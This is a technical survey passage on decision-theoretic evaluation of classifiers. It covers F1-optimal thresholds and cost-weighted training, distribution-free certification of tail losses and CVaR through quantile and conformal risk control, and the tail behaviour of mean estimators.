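Dominitz and Manski (2026) account for variation across training samples. They define the regret for a group of patients as |p − c| times the probability, over training samples, that the resulting prediction leads to the wrong decision. They average this regret over groups and judge a combination of predictor and threshold by the largest average over all the true probabilities considered possible. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) object that the usual tests on held-out data don't account for how performance would vary over the training samples that researchers might have drawn.

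If a model can represent the true probabilities and has unlimited data, c is the best threshold and the maximum regret is zero. Researchers can then publish probabilities and let each user set a threshold. A model too simple to represent the true probabilities doesn't have this guarantee.

Dominitz and Manski computed maximum regret for four equally large groups with c = 1/2 in each. They tried 194,481 combinations of true probabilities, and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for each group. The table gives the maximum regret with unlimited data. Without any data, the lowest attainable maximum regret is 0.50.

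| Predictor | Any risks possible: threshold 1/2 | Any risks possible: best thresholds | Risk known not to fall from group 1 to group 4: threshold 1/2 | Risk known not to fall from group 1 to group 4: best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, used for every group | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Logistic curve | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
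| Separate rate for each group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biggest improvement comes from pairing the overall rate with thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for groups 1 to 4. If half of all patients are ill, this rule treats only groups 3 and 4. The thresholds reflect an assumption that the predictor does not include, that risk rises from group to group, and the gain depends on that assumption being correct. If everyone in groups 1 and 2 were ill and everyone else healthy, the rule would make the wrong decision for every patient, with a regret of 0.5.

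A common threshold can also lead to worse decisions when groups have different values of c. Suppose two equally large groups have c = 0.1 and c = 0.9. Treating everyone in the first group and no one in the second requires no data and has a maximum regret of 0.1. Using the true probabilities with a common threshold of 1/2 has a maximum regret of 0.4, because a patient in the first group with a risk just under 1/2 gets no treatment. US guidelines for preventing breast cancer apply a 1.7% threshold to all women. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for this in the documentation and think it curious that the threshold doesn't vary with age or other illnesses.

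With only ten training cases per group, the maximum regret of separate group rates at threshold 1/2 was 0.04. When the threshold is wrong, a small sample can do better than unlimited data. Suppose the correct threshold c is 0.5, the true risk is 0.15 and the planner uses a threshold of 0.1. With unlimited data the planner always treats, which is wrong because the risk is below c. With ten cases the planner treats only if at least two of the ten are ill, which happens 46% of the time.

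## How are classifiers built for F1 and other metrics that are not averages?

The thresholds in the previous section follow from the costs of false alarms and misses, but for many tasks, such as finding the relevant documents in an archive, nobody has stated those costs. Accuracy is a poor substitute when positive cases are rare. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) gives the example of 100 cases with 5 positives, where a classifier that always says no is 95% accurate but useless. Researchers working on such tasks usually report F1 or a similar metric instead.

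### Precision, recall, F1 and balanced error

Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the shares of all cases that are correct yeses, false alarms, misses and correct noes, and let π = TP + FN be the share of positive cases.

- Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of yes answers that are right.
- Recall is TP/π, the share of positive cases that get a yes.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out to 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).
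- Balanced error is the average of the error rates on positive and negative cases, (FN/π + FP/(1 − π))/2.

π is fixed for a given population, so FP and FN determine the shares of true positives and true negatives. A general metric is any function of FP and FN. Most of the theory concerns ratio metrics, whose numerator and denominator are each a weighted sum of FP and FN plus a constant. F1, accuracy and balanced error all have this form.

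F1 is not an average of per-case losses, as the first section noted. If 100 cases are positive and there are no false alarms, the first hit raises F1 from 0 to 0.020, while the hundredth raises it from 0.995 to 1. ERM therefore aims at something else. (Balanced error is easier. Once π is known, it is an average loss in which a miss counts 1/π and a false alarm 1/(1 − π), apart from the factor of one half.)

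Suppose a population has four groups, which make up 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 of it, and their members are positive with probability 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05, respectively. The overall share of positives is then 0.315.

| Groups that get a yes | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.434 | 76.5% | 0.364 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.683 | 80.5% | 0.232 |
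| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.712 | 76.5% | 0.193 |
| All | 0.315 | 1 | 0.479 | 31.5% | 0.5 |

The most accurate classifier labels the first two groups positive. Labeling the third group positive as well lowers accuracy by four points but gives the best F1, 0.712. The most accurate classifier has an F1 of 0.683, so its metric regret under F1 is 0.712 − 0.683 = 0.029.

### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

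Write m = TP + FP for the share of cases that get a yes, so that F1 = 2TP/(π + m), and let F\* be the highest F1 that any classifier can reach. Then 2TP/(π + m) ≤ F\* for every classifier, which rearranges to

2TP − F\* · m ≤ F\* · π.

The best classifier turns this into an equality, so it maximizes 2TP − F\* · m. Predicting yes on a case with probability p adds 2p to the first term on average and F\* to the second, so it helps exactly when p is above F\*/2, which is 0.356 in the example.

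We get the same result by adding groups one at a time, starting with the most probable. Adding a group with probability p gives a weighted average of the current F1 and 2p, so it helps when 2p is higher than the current F1. Adding group 3, whose 2p is 0.8, raises F1 from 0.683 to 0.712, but adding group 4, whose 2p is 0.1, would lower it.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. The right label for one case therefore depends on the others. A case with probability 0.1 should be labelled positive if it is the most probable case in its batch, but not in a large batch where every other case has probability 0.5, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. If a model is uninformative and gives every case the same probability, labelling all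 of them positive maximizes F1. For a label that applies to one article in a thousand, that means 999 false alarms for each hit, and an F1 of 0.002 instead of 0. Lipton and colleagues studied a system for assigning 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, and found that tuning each label for F1 could make a system assign rare labels very often when it had lost the information needed to predict them.

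Other ratio metrics have thresholds of the same kind, and *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (Kotłowski and Dembczyński, 2018) gives a general formula for them. For Fβ, a version of F1 in which β > 1 favors recall and β < 1 favors precision, the threshold is the best Fβ divided by 1 + β². For the Jaccard index, TP/(TP + FP + FN), it is J\*/(1 + J\*), where J\* is the best attainable index. This equals F\*/2, the F1 threshold, because the Jaccard index rises and falls with F1. For balanced error, the threshold is π.

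Outside the ratio family, the best classifier may not be a threshold. In *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics*, Yan, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) give an example with three groups, whose probabilities of being positive are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 and whose population shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The metric is the H-mean, the harmonic mean of the shares of positives and negatives that the classifier gets right. Classifying only the middle group as positive gives 0.5, while the best threshold gives 0.38. Thresholds do worse here because half the population has exactly the critical probability. If the probabilities vary continuously, a threshold is optimal for a wide range of metrics.

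### Tuning a threshold on held-out cases

Nobody knows F\* in advance, so the formula can't be applied directly. The usual procedure, which Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2018), in *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, write out for two-class metrics in general, searches for the threshold instead:

1. Split the labeled cases into a training set and a validation set.
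2. Train a model on the training set to predict probabilities, for example with log loss.
3. Sort the validation cases by predicted probability.
4. Compute the F1 from saying yes to the top case only, to the top two, and so on.
5. Keep the cut-off with the highest F1 as the decision threshold for new cases.

The predictions don't have to be accurate probabilities, because only their order matters. If a model outputs half the true probability for every case, the search finds a threshold half as high, which gives the same classifier.

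Kotłowski and Dembczyński proved a bound on metric regret that shrinks as the fit in step 2 improves. If a classifier has regret r when the costs put the threshold at c = F\*/2, its metric regret under F1 is exactly 2r/(π + m). In the example, leaving out group 3 gives r = 0.2 · (0.4 − 0.356) = 0.0088, and 2 · 0.0088/0.615 is the 0.029 above. The denominator is never below π, so metric regret is at most 2r/π. If the threshold on the predicted probability is c, r is at most the square root of the excess Brier score, as shown in the previous section. A threshold chosen for the best F1 does at least as well.

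For log loss, with an excess of R over the true probabilities and a threshold tuned on n validation cases, the full bound is

metric regret ≤ (√2/π) · √R + (32/π) · √((4(1 + log n) + 2 log(16/δ))/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the validation set. The first term is the price of imperfect predictions and the second the price of tuning. Similar bounds hold for squared and exponential loss, but not for the hinge loss of support vector machines, which doesn't lead to probability estimates.

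The second term is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee, since with π = 0.315 and δ = 0.05 it falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 700,000. The bound is more useful for showing how the error scales. The error due to tuning shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and both terms grow like 1/π, so rare classes need much better predictions and many more validation cases.

### Retraining with different costs

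Tuning a threshold can fail if the model is too limited to represent the true probabilities. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill and the classifier may use only one of two tests. Test X flags 10 patients, all of them ill. Test Y flags 30 patients, of whom 18 are ill. X makes 10 errors and Y makes 14, so training for the fewest errors selects X, even though X has an F1 of 0.667 and Y has an F1 of 0.72. Changing the threshold on X cannot raise its F1, because the only other options are to flag everyone or no one.

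The remedy is to change the costs during training. The derivation above shows that the F1-optimal classifier also has the lowest total cost if a miss costs 1 − F\*/2 and a false alarm costs F\*/2. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues proved that this holds within any class of classifiers, with F\* as the best F1 in that class. Here the costs are 0.64 and 0.36, which gives X a total of 6.4 and Y a total of 5.6. Since F\* is unknown, their algorithm tries many values:

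1. Choose a grid of guesses t for the best F1.
2. For each t, train a classifier with cost 1 − t/2 for a miss and t/2 for a false alarm.
3. Compute the F1 of each classifier on validation data.
4. Keep the best one.

A coarse grid lowers F1 by at most a constant times the error in the costs divided by π, so rarer positives again require a finer grid. In theory, step 2 makes tuning a threshold unnecessary, but in the paper's experiments with linear classifiers, tuning one after the weighted training still helped.

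Bisection needs fewer training runs. It works because some classifier has an F1 above λ exactly when some classifier makes 2TP − λ(π + m) positive.

1. Start with the range from 0 to 1 for the best F1, and let λ be its midpoint.
2. Find the classifier with the lowest total cost when a miss costs 1 − λ/2 and a false alarm λ/2.
3. Compute 2TP − λ(π + m) for this classifier. If the result is positive, the best F1 is above λ, so drop the lower half of the range. Otherwise drop the upper half.
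4. Repeat with the new midpoint until the range is short enough.

In the four-group example, λ = 0.5 gives 0.58 − 0.5 · 0.815 = 0.17, so the best F1 is above 0.5. The next guess, 0.75, gives −0.03, so the best F1 is below 0.75. After five rounds the range is 0.688 to 0.719, and ten rounds would narrow it to a width of about 0.001. Every guess between 0.1 and 0.8 gives the same classifier here, so the first round already found the best one.

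### A 2025 algorithm with a finite-sample guarantee

Step 3 of bisection requires the sign of a quantity that a finite sample can only estimate. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives an algorithm, METRO, that halves the range only if the estimate is above a margin ε or below −ε, and otherwise stops and returns the current classifier. With high probability over the training draw, the F1 of the result is within 4ε/π of the best in the model class. The guarantee covers restricted classes such as linear models, whereas earlier guarantees for tuned thresholds assumed that the model could represent anything.

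The required ε grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with more data. It also depends on how well the model class can fit the surrogate loss, which is hard to estimate. Mao and colleagues therefore suggest a simpler version for practical use that tries a grid of guesses and keeps the best. They tested it on pairs of classes from three image collections, using a small neural network and five runs per method. The table gives the average F1.

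| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| ERM with a tuned threshold | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Cost-weighted training | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Cost-weighted training with a tuned threshold | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| METRO | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.971 |

METRO had the highest average in every comparison, but on CIFAR-100 its lead over the next method was smaller than the standard deviation across runs, and on SVHN it was only slightly larger (0.0031 against 0.0029).

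The large gain on CIFAR-10 is hard to attribute to optimizing F1. If the best F1 is about 0.93, the threshold that achieves it is about 0.47, which is close to the 0.5 that ERM uses, so changing the costs should matter little. A possible cause is the constant that METRO adds to keep all costs non-negative. With the constant that Mao and colleagues suggest, a correct yes has a cost of about 0.86 and a miss about 1.93. The training loss then penalizes very confident answers even when they are right, which may help the network generalize. Mao and colleagues plan to run tests on data with rare positives, which would be more informative.

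### More than two classes

With k classes, the two error rates become a confusion matrix, a k-by-k table of how often each true class receives each prediction, and a single threshold is no longer enough. *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a metric rises with correct answers and falls with errors, its best confusion matrix is also the best one for some table of costs. If the predicted probabilities are right, the best classifier for a given table picks the class with the lowest expected cost for each case. Finding the table is difficult because for ten classes it has up to 100 entries, and trying ten values for each would take up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

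For example, suppose three equally common classes have normally distributed measurements with variance 1 and means of −1, 0 and 1. The most accurate classifier finds 69% of each outer class but only 38% of the middle one. The H-mean is highest when the classifier multiplies the probability of the middle class by about 1.26 before picking the class with the largest value. The classifier then finds 54% of the middle class and 60% of each outer class, and the H-mean rises from 0.545 to 0.580.

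Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, avoid the search over cost tables by moving step by step through the confusion matrices that classifiers can achieve. For smooth metrics that are concave in the matrix, they use the Frank–Wolfe method:

1. Start with any classifier and estimate its confusion matrix.
2. Compute how fast the metric changes with each entry of the matrix, and use these rates as costs.
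3. Find the best classifier for those costs.
4. Mix it into the current classifier with a weight that shrinks from round to round. The mixture picks one of its members at random for each case.
5. Return to step 2.

For a concave metric, getting within ε of the best value takes about 1/ε rounds, not counting error from the estimated probabilities. A ratio metric needs only about log(1/ε) rounds of bisection. One such metric is a version of micro F1 that pools the hits and errors of all classes except a default class such as "nothing to report". Macro F1, the average of the separate classes' F1 scores, is neither concave nor a ratio metric, so neither guarantee applies to it.

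Macro F1 is easier to optimize when each case can have several labels at once, because the problem then splits into a separate two-class problem for each label, each with its own threshold. For micro F1, Kotłowski and Dembczyński show that a single threshold shared by all labels is enough.

### F1 of expected counts and expected F1

So far, we have treated F1 as a ratio of population shares. On a test set of fixed size, F1 is random, and a different classifier can have the highest average F1. For example, a test set might have two independent cases with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 of being positive.

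| Cases that get a yes | F1 of the expected counts | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.8/2.3 = 0.783 | 0.78 |
| Both | 2.6/3.3 = 0.788 | 0.75 |

The first column comes from putting the expected numbers of hits and errors into the formula. The second averages the F1 scores of the four possible outcomes. For instance, answering yes to both cases gives an F1 of 1 if both are positive (probability 0.36), 2/3 if only one is (0.58) and 0 if neither is (0.06).

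To maximize expected F1 directly, a program needs probabilities for every case in the test set. If the cases are independent, the best choice is to label the k most probable cases positive for some k, so there are only n + 1 candidates for n cases. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) shows how to evaluate them all in a number of steps proportional to n². *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) describes an exact method for dependent labels, which replaces the full joint distribution of m labels with an m-by-m table of probabilities.

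Ye and colleagues proved that maximizing expected F1 and using a fixed threshold agree on large test sets if the probabilities are correct and vary continuously. In their simulation with 5% positives and known true probabilities, the average F1 on 3,000 test cases was 92.7% for maximizing expected F1 and 92.3% for a fixed threshold. On 100 test cases, the averages were 63.3% and 60.7%. Maximizing expected F1 also did better with logistic regression on 90 topics of news articles, many of them rare, where its macro F1 was 39.9%, compared with 36.6% for tuned thresholds. On the seven most common topics, the thresholds did better by 0.1 points.

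The choice between tuning a threshold and maximizing expected F1 also matters if the test cases differ from the training cases. Ye and colleagues trained on balanced data and tested only on cases with a true probability below 0.5. The tuned threshold gave an F1 of 11%, and maximizing expected F1 gave 36%, because the best attainable F1 had dropped and the old threshold was too high. A fixed threshold is safer if the probabilities are wrong but their order is right. When the researchers left the intercept out of a logistic model on data with 5% positives, the tuned threshold gave an F1 of 91.8%, compared with 75.2% for maximizing expected F1.

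### The costs that F1 implies

Maximizing F1 implies a choice about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, although F1 is attractive because it seems to require no such choice. If F\* is the best attainable F1, a miss counts as (2 − F\*)/F\* times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio falls as predictions improve, from 9 when F\* is 0.2 to 3 when it is 0.5 and about 1.2 when it is 0.9. Suppose a hospital treats patients according to the F1-optimal threshold, and a new model raises the best F1 from 0.5 to 0.8. The threshold then rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and patients with a risk of 0.3 are no longer treated, although neither their illness nor the treatment has changed. This resembles Hand's objection to AUC, that the model being judged determines the weights used to judge it.

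Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cost-based decisions, where the threshold depends only on the costs and not on performance over the whole batch. They also note that swapping the positive and negative classes changes F1, which is awkward for tasks such as telling benign from malignant tumors, where both errors are serious.

Choosing a different metric still leaves the relative penalties for misses and false alarms dependent on the model or the population. Fβ lets the user put more weight on recall, but the implied penalties still depend on the best attainable score. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) analyzes half the product of precision and recall, whose best threshold is half the precision and so also varies with the model. The penalties implied by balanced error don't depend on the model, but they do depend on the population. If 1% of people are ill,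 a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

A developer can easily calculate how bad a metric implies a miss is relative to a false alarm, and compare that with the real ratio before tuning anything. In the four-group example, maximizing F1 implies that a miss is 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is really only 1.2 times as bad, the right threshold is 0.45, and the third group, with its probability of 0.4, should get a no, even though this lowers F1.

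## How can limits on tail losses be certified from a finite sample?

Once a developer has chosen a predictor and a criterion, someone still has to check that tail losses will stay within a limit on new cases. The check requires held-out cases, which were not used in training. For a single quantile, the calculation takes one line of algebra.

### The largest of 59 losses

Suppose n held-out cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as new cases, and let q be the true β-quantile of the loss. Each held-out loss falls below q with probability at most β, so all n do with probability at most βⁿ. Therefore, with confidence at least 1 − βⁿ, the largest held-out loss is at least q, and a new case's loss is then no larger than that maximum with probability at least β.

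The largest loss among 59 independent held-out cases is an upper bound on the 95% quantile of the loss with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution, because the chance that all 59 losses fall below that quantile is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The confidence refers to the draw of the held-out cases. Up to about one such sample in 20 has a largest loss below the quantile, and the sample alone isn't enough to tell whether it is one of them.

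| Quantile | Cases needed at 95% confidence | Cases needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of cases needed at confidence 1 − δ is roughly log(1/δ)/(1 − β), where 1 − β is the probability of the tail event. An event that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as much data, while raising the confidence takes much less extra data because the number grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. The same calculation applies to pass/fail tests, where certifying a failure rate of at most one in a thousand at 95% confidence takes 2,995 cases without a failure. Certifying rarer events with fewer cases requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

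With more cases than the minimum, a loss smaller than the largest can serve as the bound. In a sample of 1,000, the 39th-largest loss bounds the 95% quantile at 95% confidence. That is 12 places above the sample's own 95% quantile, which is the 51st-largest loss.

### A bound on the whole loss distribution

The largest loss in a sample is a poor basis for bounding CVaR. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the largest of 59 is 0.3. Up to 5% of new cases may then have a loss as high as 1. Half of the worst tenth could have a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0.3, so the bound on CVaR at 0.1 is 0.65. If the loss had no upper limit, there would be no bound.

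Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, use all the held-out losses instead of one:

1. Sort the n held-out losses.
2. For each position i, find a share bᵢ such that at least that share of new cases has a loss no larger than the i-th smallest held-out loss. Set the shares so that all n statements hold together with probability 1 − δ.
3. Build the most pessimistic distribution that fits these statements. A share b₁ of cases gets the smallest held-out loss, a share b₂ − b₁ gets the second smallest, and so on. The remaining 1 − bₙ gets the largest loss possible.
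4. Compute the quantile, CVaR or other rank-weighted criterion of this distribution.

The shares in step 2 don't depend on the predictor or the loss. For continuous losses, the true share of cases below the i-th smallest of n losses has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a computer can calculate the shares in advance.

When the n statements hold, every quantile of the pessimistic distribution is at least as high as the true one, and so is every weighted average of quantiles. One calculation therefore covers many criteria at once, as with the bounds for tail training, but here the criteria include the quantiles themselves. A regulator can pick the criterion after seeing the results. With bounds built for single quantiles, a developer who dislikes the bound at 95% and switches to the one at 90% has to correct for using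 both.

How the shares are set matters most in the tail. The simplest method subtracts the same amount from every observed share i/n. With 1,000 cases at 95% confidence, that amount is about 0.039, so the bound treats about 3.9% of cases as having the largest possible loss. The Berk–Jones method subtracts much less near the top, where the shares vary less. Snell and colleagues also drop its bounds on small losses, which don't affect the tail.

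### Choosing a setting by its bound

The same method can tune a predictor, for example by choosing its decision threshold. With m candidate settings, the developer computes each bound at confidence 1 − δ/m. All m bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer can choose the setting with the lowest bound and that bound is still valid. The required sample size grows slowly with m. With 100 settings, the largest-loss rule needs 149 cases, compared with 59 for a single setting.

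Snell and colleagues tested this on detecting 80 kinds of object in photographs from the MS-COCO collection, with a loss that combines missed and wrongly reported objects. The setting was the score above which the system reports an object. These are averages over 1,000 trials at 95% confidence:

| Criterion | Bound from the method best suited to it | Bound from Berk–Jones | Loss on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
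| Mean | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Quantile | 0.166 | 0.179 | 0.13 |
| CVaR | 0.419 | 0.453 | 0.21 |

The best bound on CVaR was twice the CVaR on test data, and the equal-subtraction method's bound was 0.971, too high to be useful. Choosing the setting by the bound on the mean instead of the bound on CVaR would be better for many users, because it lowered the guaranteed mean from 0.107 to 0.088 and raised the guaranteed CVaR only from 0.453 to 0.472.

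### Measures of unequal treatment

*Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to measures of how unevenly losses are spread across people. One such measure is the Gini coefficient, which is the average absolute difference between the losses of two random cases, divided by twice the mean loss. Predictor A from the first section has a Gini coefficient of 0.71, and predictor B, which has the same loss on every case, has a coefficient of 0.

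The Gini coefficient has the mean in its denominator, so an upper bound on it also requires a lower bound on the mean. Deng and colleagues therefore bound the loss distribution from both sides. These bounds also limit differences between groups, such as in median loss. Deng and colleagues applied the method to moderating toxic comments, analyzing cell images and recommending films.

A certified limit on inequality does not by itself limit how large the losses are. Adding 10 to each of A's losses cuts its Gini coefficient to 0.12 but makes everyone worse off.

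### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss instead. Their method applies when a setting λ can make the predictor more cautious, and raising λ never increases the loss on any case. For instance, marking more pixels of a scan as tumor never increases the share of the tumor that the model misses. If B is the largest possible loss and t the tolerance, the method uses the smallest λ for which

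(Σ Lᵢ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ t.

The formula assigns the new case the worst possible loss. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss is at most t. Under mild conditions its expected loss is also at least t − 2B/(n + 1), which is close to t when n is large.

This is an average over draws of both the held-out cases and the new case. In a test on tumor images with 1,000 held-out cases and a tolerance of 0.1, the loss averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results were roughly normal, the loss was above 0.1 in about 45% of the splits, though part of that spread comes from having only 781 test images.

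The same difference arises with the largest-loss rule. A new loss exceeds the largest of 19 exchangeable losses with probability at most 1/20, so 19 cases are enough for a 5% limit on average across samples. But with continuous losses, 38% of samples of 19 have a largest loss below the true 95% quantile, and in those samples more than 5% of new cases will exceed that largest loss. Reducing the 38% to below 5% takes 59 cases. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls the weaker guarantee marginal validity and the stronger one a calibration-conditional certificate.

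### Conformal methods for CVaR

Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their approach could control CVaR. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can, using the cut-off formula from tail training. For any fixed cut-off, the formula bounds the CVaR by an ordinary average of a transformed loss, and conformal risk control applies to that average. The guarantee covers the CVaR pooled over both draws, which is the quantity Besbes and Rieger studied.

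The developer has to fix the cut-off without looking at the held-out cases, unless the bound holds for all the candidate cut-offs at once. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) gives such a bound for a grid of cut-offs. Its limit on CVaR holds with probability 1 − δ over the held-out data.

Making a finished model more cautious can make it perform badly at its main task. In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, existing models adjusted to miss only 1% of tumor pixels wrongly flagged up to 80% of healthy ones. They therefore include the calibration in training. They use half of each mini-batch to set λ and the other half to measure performance at that λ, and the gradient accounts for the model's effect on λ. After training, they set the final λ on fresh held-out cases, which preserves the guarantee.

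This cut false positives by 23% to 42% on average. On a battery-trading task with a limit on the CVaR of financial losses, it improved the trading objective by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with calibrating after training. Fine-tuning on the trading objective without the calibration step brought no improvement.

### Losses that can rise as well as fall

The conformal rule can fail badly when the loss doesn't move in one direction as λ rises. Suppose 100 settings each have a loss of 1 on 30% of cases, independently of each other, and are followed by one setting whose loss is always 0. With a tolerance of 0.2 and 50 held-out cases, each bad setting has only a 4% chance of passing, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of them passes. The rule takes the first setting that passes, so the expected loss is 0.295. With 500 held-out cases, the bad settings practically never pass.

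In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove that when conformal risk control chooses among m settings using n cases, the expected loss exceeds the tolerance by at most an amount of order √(log m/n), if one setting is known to be safe. For losses between 0 and 1 and 100 settings, the excess is at most 0.056 with 1,000 cases and 0.018 with 10,000. They also prove that this rule cannot achieve a better rate in general.

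*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies on stability instead. If leaving out one case raises the expected loss of the chosen setting by at most s, the developer can run the rule with a tolerance of t − s. In one test, an image classifier could decline to answer, and the goal was 90% accuracy on the images it did answer. With 1,000 held-out cases, s was estimated at 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above 90% with the corrected one. A method that guaranteed the accuracy at 90% confidence was much more cautious. The estimate of s comes from resampling the held-out data, and Angelopoulos has not proved that it is reliable.

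### Tighter bounds from counting placements

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that older tail bounds held in every trial of its experiments, although the target was 90%. The paper's method instead uses the n held-out losses to divide the range of losses into n + 1 bins, and considers every way that m new losses could fall into them. With two held-out losses and two new ones, there are six equally likely placements. For each placement, the method moves every new loss to the top of its bin and computes the criterion. The bound is the value that the criterion does not exceed in a share 1 − δ of the placements.

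With 200 held-out cases, 500 test cases and a tolerance of 0.4, the method's CVaR over the worst fifth of MS-COCO images was on average 0.082 away from the tolerance, compared with 0.325 for truncated Berk–Jones. For the average of the quantiles from 85% to 95%, the gap was 0.066, compared with 0.309. The method met the tolerance in 90.4% to 95.9% of trials across three tasks.

The proof of the finite-sample guarantee appears to have a gap. All placements of the new losses among the held-out losses are equally likely before anyone sees the held-out losses, but not afterward. If the held-out losses are low, more new losses will land in the top bin. This doesn't matter for a single quantile, because the held-out losses don't affect how the placements rank. For CVaR they can change the ranking, so the guarantee is so far supported only by experiments.

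### The draws behind each guarantee

When held-out cases are used to choose the setting, their draw counts as part of the training draw. The original model's training data stay fixed in all four guarantees.

| Method | Role of the held-out draw | Role of the test draw |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | The limit holds for at least a share 1 − δ of samples | The criterion applies to this draw alone |
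| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Averaged | Averaged |
| Yeh and colleagues | Pooled with the test draw | CVaR of the pooled losses |
| Shi and colleagues | The claimed probability 1 − δ covers this draw and the test batch together | The criterion applies to a batch of m cases |

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

All of these guarantees can fail if the new cases come from a different distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that reweighting the held-out cases restores their guarantee if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become. For an unknown shift, their bound is the tolerance plus B times the sum of the distances between each held-out case's distribution and the new one, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 held-out cases, a distance of only 0.001 for each adds B to the bound, which makes it useless.

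Using only recent data reduces the shift but leaves few tail cases. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) tested three models that forecast the daily loss a market index should exceed on 1% of days. Actual losses exceeded the forecasts on 1.83% to 4.05% of days. Recalibrating on recent data brought most of these rates close to 1%, but one adaptive method still had rates of 1.54% to 1.89%. Its windows of 252 trading days contained only two or three days beyond the 1% mark. Even with no shift, certifying a 99% quantile at 95% confidence takes 299 days, which is more than a year of trading.

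## Is the algorithm that is best on average also best with high confidence?

A certificate from held-out cases applies to one trained predictor. Someone choosing a learning algorithm before collecting data must also account for the randomness of the training set, and usually picks the algorithm with the lowest excess risk on average over training sets. But most users train only once, so they may care more about quantile risk, the level that excess risk stays within on, say, 99.9% of training draws. In some problems one algorithm is best by both measures, but in others an algorithm with the best possible average has a tail about as bad as Markov's inequality allows.

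### The sample mean and its tail

Estimating a mean is the simplest case. Suppose n independent observations come from a distribution with unknown mean μ and variance at most σ². The sample mean has an expected squared error of at most σ²/n, and no estimator has a lower worst case over all such distributions. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared error (a step known as Chebyshev's inequality) gives

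|sample mean − μ| ≤ σ√(1/(nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 1.0, and some distributions come very close to it. Suppose each observation is 0, except that one time in a million it is 1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. The distribution has mean 0 and variance 1. About one sample in a thousand contains an extreme value, and its sample mean is nearly always off by 1. In all other samples, the sample mean is exactly right.

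The expected squared error here is 0.001, the same as for normal data with variance 1, but with normal data the sample mean is within 0.10 of μ on 99.9% of samples. Olivier Catoni's paper *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) started much of the work on this gap. Catoni acknowledges in the introduction that the sample mean is minimax for squared error, but writes that "its deviations tell a different story".

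### Median of means

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey estimators with much better tails. The median of means is the easiest to analyze:

1. Choose a failure probability δ and set k to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, where log is the natural logarithm.
2. Split the observations into k blocks of about equal size.
3. Compute the average of each block.
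4. Report the median of the k averages.

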